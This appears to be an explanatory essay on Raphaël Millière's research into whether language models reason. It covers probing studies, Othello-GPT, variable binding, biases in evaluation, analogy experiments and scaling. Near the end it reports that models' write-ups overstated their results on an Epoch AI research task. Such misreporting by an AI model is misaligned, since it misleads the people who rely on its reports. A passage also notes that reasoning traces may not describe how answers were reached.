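Now w · h′ is zero for every sentence, so this probe can no longer separate singular from plural. Another probe might still find number information in a different direction, so researchers repeat the procedure until new probes fail. They also try to leave other information intact, because random damage could also ruin the model's grammar. If the model then stops making verbs agree with their subjects, it was using the number information. According to Millière and Buckner, Lasri and colleagues (2022) found this kind of impairment when they erased number information from a model.

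To test for error, researchers look at sentences that the model gets wrong, such as when it continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". If the probe classifies the subject as singular, the model may have misrepresented its number. Researchers can then push the activation to the plural side, for example by subtracting the component along w twice instead of once, which reverses the sign of w · h. If the model then gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the misrepresentation probably caused the error. In a similar experiment in 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's performance on agreement by altering activations that a probe had identified.

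Millière and Buckner have become more cautious about this last test. In 2024 they listed the capacity for error as a criterion alongside the other two. In 2026 they say that correcting a state supports calling it mistaken only if one already has a theory of what the state is supposed to track. For grammatical number, the training task suggests such a theory. A model that loses track of the subject predicts the wrong verb form, so pretraining favours states that keep track of it. But grammatical number is a feature of language, so this doesn't settle whether a model has states about cabinets or keys.

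### Othello-GPT

The best-known application of these methods outside grammar is a study of the board game Othello by Li and colleagues (2023), which Nanda and colleagues (2023) followed up. Othello is played on 64 squares, and a legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on what is already on the board. Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts that listed the squares players had chosen and never showed the board.

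In the follow-up work, Nanda and colleagues could still read the state of the board from the model's activations with linear probes. When they altered an activation to encode a different disc on one square, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board, even though the transcript was the same. Othello-GPT thus passes the tests for information and use, and Millière and Buckner count it as having a world model in a minimal sense, meaning an internal structure that mirrors the game's and that the model's success depends on.

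Millière and Buckner cite two later studies, both from 2024, that complicate this result. The studies suggest that Othello-GPT works out the state of the board using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined output is usually right, rather than one compact, consistent method. There is also no evidence that it plays out future moves to find a winning one, although it was trained only to predict moves, not to win.

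These findings are compatible. The model tracks the board, which someone who knew only that it predicts the next move might not have guessed. But it does so with a patchwork of rules, which is closer to what sceptics expect. Whether that counts as a "world model" depends on how much coherence the term requires.

### How a small transformer learned to follow variables

Millière has done an experiment of this kind himself. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, study how a network learns to track which value belongs to which variable. Ordinary computers do this with addressable memory, where a variable's name leads to where its value is stored. Transformers have no such component, and critics of neural networks have long argued that networks without one would struggle with systematic thought.

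Each program in the study has 16 lines that assign a digit or another variable to a letter, and a final line that asks for the value of one letter. A shorter example is k=2, b=7, j=k, p=b, w=j, followed by the query #w. Answering it requires going from w to j to k to 2, while ignoring b and p. The real programs require one to four such steps and contain other chains as distractors. Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 programs and kept 49,000 for the final test. Their model resembled GPT-2, with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters.

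The model learned in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit, but not which one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | about 56% | Pick the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | Follow the chain of assignments |

The middle phase's shortcut worked well because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. When the answer was on the first line, the model was already right more than 90% of the time without following any chain.

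To find out how the final model worked, Wu and colleagues ran it on pairs of programs that differed only in the digit at the start of the relevant chain. They copied activations from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed to the new digit. This let them trace the digit's path through the network. In the example above, the path would go from k=2 to j=k, then to w=j, and finally to the query. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, passed the digit along at each step. One head handled both the second and third steps, which suggests the model had learned something reusable.

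The model had in effect turned its residual stream, the vector at each token position that successive layers read and update, into addressable memory for this information. Wu and colleagues found one small set of directions there for digits and another for variable names. When they swapped only the digit directions between two programs, the intervention had the expected effect 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the variable-name directions.

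The final model still uses its first shortcut, however, when the answer is on the first line. The chain-following mechanism overrides this shortcut only where it would give the wrong answer. The account of the mechanism is also incomplete, because on programs with four steps the researchers could trace the digit only partway along the chain, even though the model solves these programs too.

The comparison between phases is the most useful part for the autocomplete argument. The same network, with the same objective and data, was predicting the next token at both step 10,000 and step 100,000. Between those steps, it went from guessing based on a line's position to working through the program. Researchers could only find that difference by testing the network and looking inside it.

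### What small models leave open

Neither experiment shows that ChatGPT or Claude follows rules in this way. Wu and colleagues trained their network at length on a single task with clean data. A commercial LLM is thousands of times larger and learns from messy text on many subjects, where shortcuts may work well enough that nothing more general develops. The experiments show that training can produce systematic mechanisms in a transformer, but they don't show that it usually does.

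Some evidence comes from larger models. Feng and Steinhardt, whose work Wu and colleagues discuss, found that sufficiently large models in two families, Pythia and LLaMA, attach a kind of tag to things and their attributes to keep track of which belongs to which. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Millière and Buckner cite, report that LLMs can form a general circuit for syllogisms. But what the model has learned about the world can override that circuit, especially when a valid conclusion is unbelievable, so an LLM can have a general mechanism and still fail to apply it.

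Outsiders can't run such experiments on most commercial models, because the companies don't release the weights. Alexander describes Anthropic's study of how its own model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction in the most literal sense, but "it predicts the next token" is still a poor description of how Claude does it. The study found that Claude tracks its position in the line along a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating such curves.

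### What the objective, the data and the architecture can show

The training task, next-word prediction, is still evidence about what a model can do. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used it to predict that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One of their tests was a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

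It also did worse with a shift of 12 places than with a shift of 13, which is far more common online. It turned a sentence about something not having been planned from the beginning into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy, Yao and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o1, which had been through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports large improvements. The model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and at the less common task of forming them from the second letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues conclude that one has to consider every kind of optimization a system has gone through, not only next-word prediction.

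GPT-4 and o1 are long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026. But the researchers predicted the pattern from the training objective and then found it, which is a success for their approach. It doesn't make the autocomplete argument sound, though. GPT-4 had practically no chance of guessing an unlikely sentence by luck, so even its 13% accuracy suggests that it sometimes applied the cipher. McCoy and colleagues also don't expect a model's training objective to explain all of its properties.

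Millière also reasons from the training objective when it is relevant. He and Coelho Mollo argue from what pretraining rewards that it usually gives a model no states about the world. They link that premise to their conclusion with a theory of what makes a state be about something. Anyone who concludes that a model cannot reason because it was trained to predict the next token needs a similar premise about reasoning.

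Another objection, from Rogers (2024), is that researchers can often trace an LLM's surprising abilities to its training data. It isn't surprising that an LLM trained on thousands of chess games produces plausible moves. Millière and Buckner accept this as a reason to doubt grand claims about abilities that appear from nowhere. But knowing where an ability came from doesn't show how it works. One model might memorize common openings, while another uses the same games to learn to keep track of the board.

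Researchers can separate such possibilities by controlling the training data. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which subjects were right next to their verbs. The models still got agreement right when many words separated the two, a pattern they could not have copied from the training text. Nobody can control a commercial LLM's data this way after it has been trained, so memorization is harder to rule out for those models.

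Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, provides the firmest limits on what a model can do. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it provably cannot solve some problems with many dependent steps in a single pass. Millière and Buckner accept this limit but note that a model can solve a larger class of problems if it writes out intermediate steps, because each new token gives it another pass through the network.

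These limits come from the architecture and would apply to a transformer whatever its training task, so they don't support the claim that LLMs only predict tokens. They also concern solving every case of a problem, however long. A network that can't do that may still solve all the cases people actually give it, and they have to test it to find out.

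## Fluent behaviour as evidence: overclaiming and underclaiming

Millière thinks people misread the behaviour of language models in both directions. Enthusiasts treat fluent text or a high test score as proof of a mind, while sceptics treat a silly mistake as proof that the model has no real ability. In his essays and talks for the public, he mostly criticizes the enthusiasts. Some of his recent research is about the sceptics' mistake, which he thinks has had much less attention.

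### LaMDA, scaling and companion chatbots

Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient, told the Washington Post, "I know a person when I talk to it." In his 2022 Nautilus essay, Millière replied that compelling text is not by itself evidence of sentience or human-like intelligence. Language models reflect what people have written online, and he warned that users could get lost in the reflection like Narcissus. A model also adapts to its prompt, so if someone asks it leading questions about a sentient AI, it will answer like one. LaMDA would probably have talked about its feelings whether or not it had any, so the conversation could not show whether it was sentient.

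The essay also criticizes the slogan "Scaling is all you need", which some researchers had adopted to suggest that larger versions of existing models might lead to artificial general intelligence. Millière agreed that scaling had worked surprisingly well, but thought that such talk made people overconfident in what the models wrote. At about that time, he said on the podcast The Inside View that the curves behind the slogan show how well a model predicts the next token. That is at best a proxy for intelligence, so nobody could extend the curves to find out when a model would match a human.

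In the summary of his Congreso Futuro talk, Millière writes that people's habit of reading human traits into chatbots is particularly problematic when companies design them as virtual companions. He thinks it would help to explain how chatbots work and to market and use them responsibly.

Explanation may not be enough, though. Millière and Buckner cite a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. More frequent users tended to attribute more. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to dispel the impression, although people can use a chatbot often without learning how it works.

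Most experts disagree with the public here. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current LLMs are unlikely to be conscious. Some experts think consciousness depends on the detailed workings of living, metabolizing bodies, which would rule out silicon chips. Others think a machine could be conscious, but that transformers lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops and a "global workspace" that combines information from different parts of the system. Engineers might add those features, so Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey leaves open whether later systems could be conscious. They add in a note that this possibility doesn't make building a conscious system desirable.

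### Why a good answer can mislead

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Cheating lets a student perform well without competence, and panic can make a student who knows the material perform badly.

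The most common way for an LLM to "cheat" is contamination, when test questions or very similar ones appear in its training data. Suppose 40 questions on a 100-question test have leaked, and a model recites those answers but can solve only half of the questions it has never seen. It scores 40 + 30 = 70, but it would score about 50 on a fresh test.

A model may also rely on shallow cues, patterns that happen to go with the right answer. Millière and Buckner mention LLMs that solve advanced mathematics problems but fail on variations of the riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If someone changes the riddle to two kilograms of feathers and the model still replies that the metal and feathers weigh the same, it has probably recognized the riddle without working out the answer. In his research statement, *Research Topics*, Millière complains that the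 AI industry's standard benchmarks are easy to game and often lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability they are supposed to.

Many recent models write out a "reasoning trace", or chain of thought, before they reply, but reading it may not avoid these problems. When a person does long division on paper, each line is the input to the next, so a mistake on one line usually ruins the result. Millière and Buckner cite 2025 experiments by Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues which suggest that a model's answer doesn't always depend on its trace in this way. A trace's logical validity had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical traces.

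Models still solve more problems when they write traces. Millière and Rathkopf cite Dutta and colleagues (2024), who studied models' internal processing and found that models draw on the intermediate steps to assemble an answer. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a trace can contribute to a computation without accurately describing it. A convincing trace is therefore weak evidence about how a model reached its answer.

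### Two ways to underrate a model

Sceptics often cite contamination and shallow cues, and Millière agrees with them about both. But he objects that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence only to an LLM's successes, which they explain away, while taking its failures at face value. He and Charles Rathkopf, a philosopher at the research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, write about this asymmetry in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Rathkopf and Millière, 2026), which the journal Computational Linguistics published in June 2026.

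They call the first bias auxiliary oversight, the tendency to assume that a model must lack a competence if it fails a test of it. This assumption ignores auxiliary factors, which can impair performance without being part of the competence itself.

Their main example is a study of grammar by Hu and Frank (2024), who compared two ways of testing whether a model knows that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". One is to ask the model which sentence is better and tell it to reply with 1 or 2. The other is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences.

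With some invented numbers, suppose that after "every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.02 and "have" 0.0004, and that "studied" is equally likely after either. The probabilities of the other words cancel out, so the difference between the sentences' log probabilities is

ln(0.02 / 0.0004) = ln 50 ≈ 3.9

in favour of the grammatical one. The model passes easily. When someone asks it the explicit question, it might still give "1" a probability of 0.45 and "2" 0.55, and so pick the wrong sentence. Hu and Frank found that the direct comparison often gives better results. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following it, as anyone knows who speaks a language well but can't explain its rules.

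Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, LLMs did as well as people or better.

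A model may also have too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues (2025) that can refine its internal state as many times as the user allows before it produces a word. One task was to fill a gap in a sentence about somebody who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

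The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, affects how people judge success. It is the tendency to assume that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with addition. To add 47 and 38, most people add 7 and 8, write down 5, carry the 1, and get 85. A network could instead place the numbers from 0 to 99 around a circle, 3.6 degrees apart. It would turn 47 into an angle of 169.2° and 38 into 136.8°, add the angles to get 306°, and divide by 3.6 to get 85. People don't add this way, but the method works for every pair of these numbers whose sum is below 100.

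For Millière and Rathkopf, competence depends on how general the method is. A table of memorized sums would not be competence, because it is useless for any sum that isn't in it. The circle method is limited too, because it gives 25 for 47 + 78 instead of 125. This limit, rather than the use of angles, is a good reason to say that the network has not mastered addition.

Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point for deciding what to look for in an LLM. One could object that human thought has to be the standard as well, because it is the only clear example of thought expressed in language. But if the definition of an ability includes facts about how the brain implements it, an LLM lacks the ability by definition and there is nothing left to investigate.

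### The analogy experiments

Millière had already helped run experiments that test for both kinds of error. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) gave people and LLMs puzzles that the models were very unlikely to have seen in training. In the first study, each puzzle paired words with symbols. If "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" should go with c c. The second study required knowledge about the things the words named. A horse was four asterisks, a chicken two exclamation marks and an ant six exclamation marks, so a human should be two asterisks. The symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal, and the number of symbols shows how many legs it has.

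The researchers tested 194 people, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, and seven models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-405B, Falcon-40B and Pythia-12B. Each person answered four questions of one type and saw the correct answer after each. The models received the earlier questions and answers in their prompts, so both groups had comparable information. An analogy can have more than one defensible solution, so the researchers measured how often a response matched their reference answer.

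On the basic word puzzles, Pythia matched none of the reference answers and GPT-3 matched about half. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama-405B did not do significantly worse than people. A harder version mixed several body parts with the clothes that cover them, which made it difficult to guess the answers from the symbols alone. People and Claude 3 both scored about 0.7 on this version, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B scored about 0.35.

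Claude 3 also kept up with people on every version of the second study. GPT-4 outscored people, about 0.7 to 0.4, when the symbols encoded two categories, such as a relative's gender and generation. But its score fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 when it had to produce the right number of symbols.

Some changes lowered the models' scores much more than people's. Reordering the example pairs made no real difference to people, but all three of the best models did significantly worse. The researchers also replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", so that the sensible strategy was to ignore them and continue the pattern of symbols. Compared with the basic puzzles, people's scores fell by about 0.15, Claude 3's by about 0.5 and GPT-4's by 0.4 to 0.6. GPT-4 and Claude 3 could continue the same patterns well without any words, so the words seem to have interfered. Only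 14 people took the versions with random words, so the size of the human drop is uncertain.

These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what LLMs can do at the end of 2026. The study is more useful as an example of how to interpret mixed results. Musker and colleagues conclude that the best models can reason by analogy about as well as people on many of the tasks, but probably do it differently.

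### Can anything count against competence?

Whenever a model fails, its defenders can blame auxiliary factors such as the prompt, the lack of examples or too little computation before answering. If they always do, the claim that the model is competent can't be tested.

Musker and colleagues show how to avoid this. They suspected that GPT-4 failed the puzzles about legs because it was bad at counting, so they gave it a simpler task that required the right number of characters but no analogy. GPT-4 failed that task too, which supports their suspicion. They found no similar explanation for the models' sensitivity to the order of the examples or to random words, and concluded that these failures probably reflect a real difference from human reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf add that the most direct way to find out whether a side factor caused a failure is to look inside the model.

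Another reply, which is not Millière's own, is that a failure can be evidence against competence without proving its absence. Suppose that side factors make a competent model fail a test 30% of the time, while an incompetent one fails 90% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking competence is 50% likely should lower that probability to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25% after one failure, and to 10% after a second failure on a test with the same failure rates but unrelated side factors. Failures would provide no evidence only if competent models failed as often as incompetent ones.

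Deciding what is auxiliary is harder. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that LLMs did well at letter puzzles, such as changing M N O the way A B C changes to A B E. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then gave models a shuffled alphabet, and performance fell. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which LLMs struggled to do without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

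But part of solving the puzzle is seeing that the last letter has moved two places, and it is unclear whether counting those places is a side task or part of the analogy. If a tool does the counting, the critic can say the tool has supplied the missing ability. Millière and Rathkopf require an auxiliary factor to be conceptually independent of the competence. That rule is reasonable, but people who disagree about what analogy involves will apply it differently.

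### Is talking to the model enough?

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever object from the other side. They think that ordinary conversation already justifies saying that LLMs have beliefs and intentions, so there is no need to look inside the model. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) singles out their book as an unusually broad defence of attributing mental states to LLMs. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, begin with a simple observation: if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that the answer is Paris. They then add a chain of links between mental states:

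1. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.
2. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
3. Anything with intentions has goals, and anything that can choose actions to reach its goals can reason.

In "Going Whole Hog", Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They leave out consciousness, so their argument would not support Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. Like Millière, they reject "just autocomplete" arguments. They also describe a "Performance–Existence Fallacy", the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mental capacities, which is close to Millière's auxiliary oversight. They point out that small children talk nonsense, yet nobody doubts that children have minds.

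They argue against demanding mechanistic evidence on the grounds that humans are black boxes too. People worked out that others have beliefs long before anyone could measure a neuron, so it seems unfair to hold LLMs to a higher standard.

Millière and Buckner summarize this argument without rebutting it directly, but Millière's paper with Rathkopf contains the basis for a reply. Psychologists can infer a lot from a person's behaviour because they already know a great deal about how people typically work. For example, when a person names the capital of France, nobody has to ask whether they have read trillions of words and memorized the reply. We have no reason to assume in advance that this background knowledge also applies to LLMs.

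The word "answer" is also ambiguous, though Millière doesn't make this point. In a weak sense, a system answers a question if it produces the right text in response. Anyone can observe ChatGPT doing this, but a search engine can do it too, and it doesn't follow that the system has intentions. In a stronger sense, answering means saying something in order to inform someone. That does require intentions, but a sceptic will deny that we can simply observe ChatGPT doing it. Cappelen and Dever anticipate part of this problem and spend a chapter arguing that people mean such descriptions literally, but people can mean a description literally and still be wrong.

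Cappelen and Dever are right that examining a model's internals is no guarantee either. Millière and Buckner describe a study by Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) of probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Some of the probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on. Millière does not always demand mechanistic evidence, since the analogy study is purely behavioural. He and Buckner recommend both controlled experiments and causal studies of a model's internals. A record of good answers may be enough for everyday purposes, such as deciding whether to ask a chatbot about European capitals.

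### Scaling, four years later

In the 2022 Nautilus essay, Millière wrote that there were compelling reasons to doubt that training larger models on more data "without further innovation" would ever replicate human-like intelligence. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

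This success does not depend on fluency, because Lean rejects a false step however well someone words it. Contamination can't explain it either, since there was no known proof for the training data to contain. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). His guidance makes it harder to say how much Claude could have done alone, and the proof doesn't show how Claude found its steps. But anyone who holds that LLMs succeed only on problems close to their training examples now has to define "close" very broadly.

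*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that the models' write-ups overstated these results. Someone who read only the write-ups would have been misled in the way Millière warned about in 2022. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are harder to interpret.

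Millière's sentence about scaling is still defensible, because developers did innovate by adding post-training for reasoning and letting models think for longer before replying. It was also a safe claim, because AI companies rarely make a model larger without changing anything else. He said in the Inside View interview that even the models of 2022 had needed small changes to their architecture.

In the same interview he gave a riskier test of his doubts. He said that if very large models reached human level on the hardest benchmarks of the day "with minimal changes to the architecture", it would give him pause and perhaps more faith in scale. Post-training for reasoning changes how a model learns but can leave the transformer architecture unchanged. By that standard, the progress since 2022 counts more heavily against his doubts than the wording of the essay suggests. Outsiders can't say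 exactly how much more, because the leading companies no longer publish their models' full designs.
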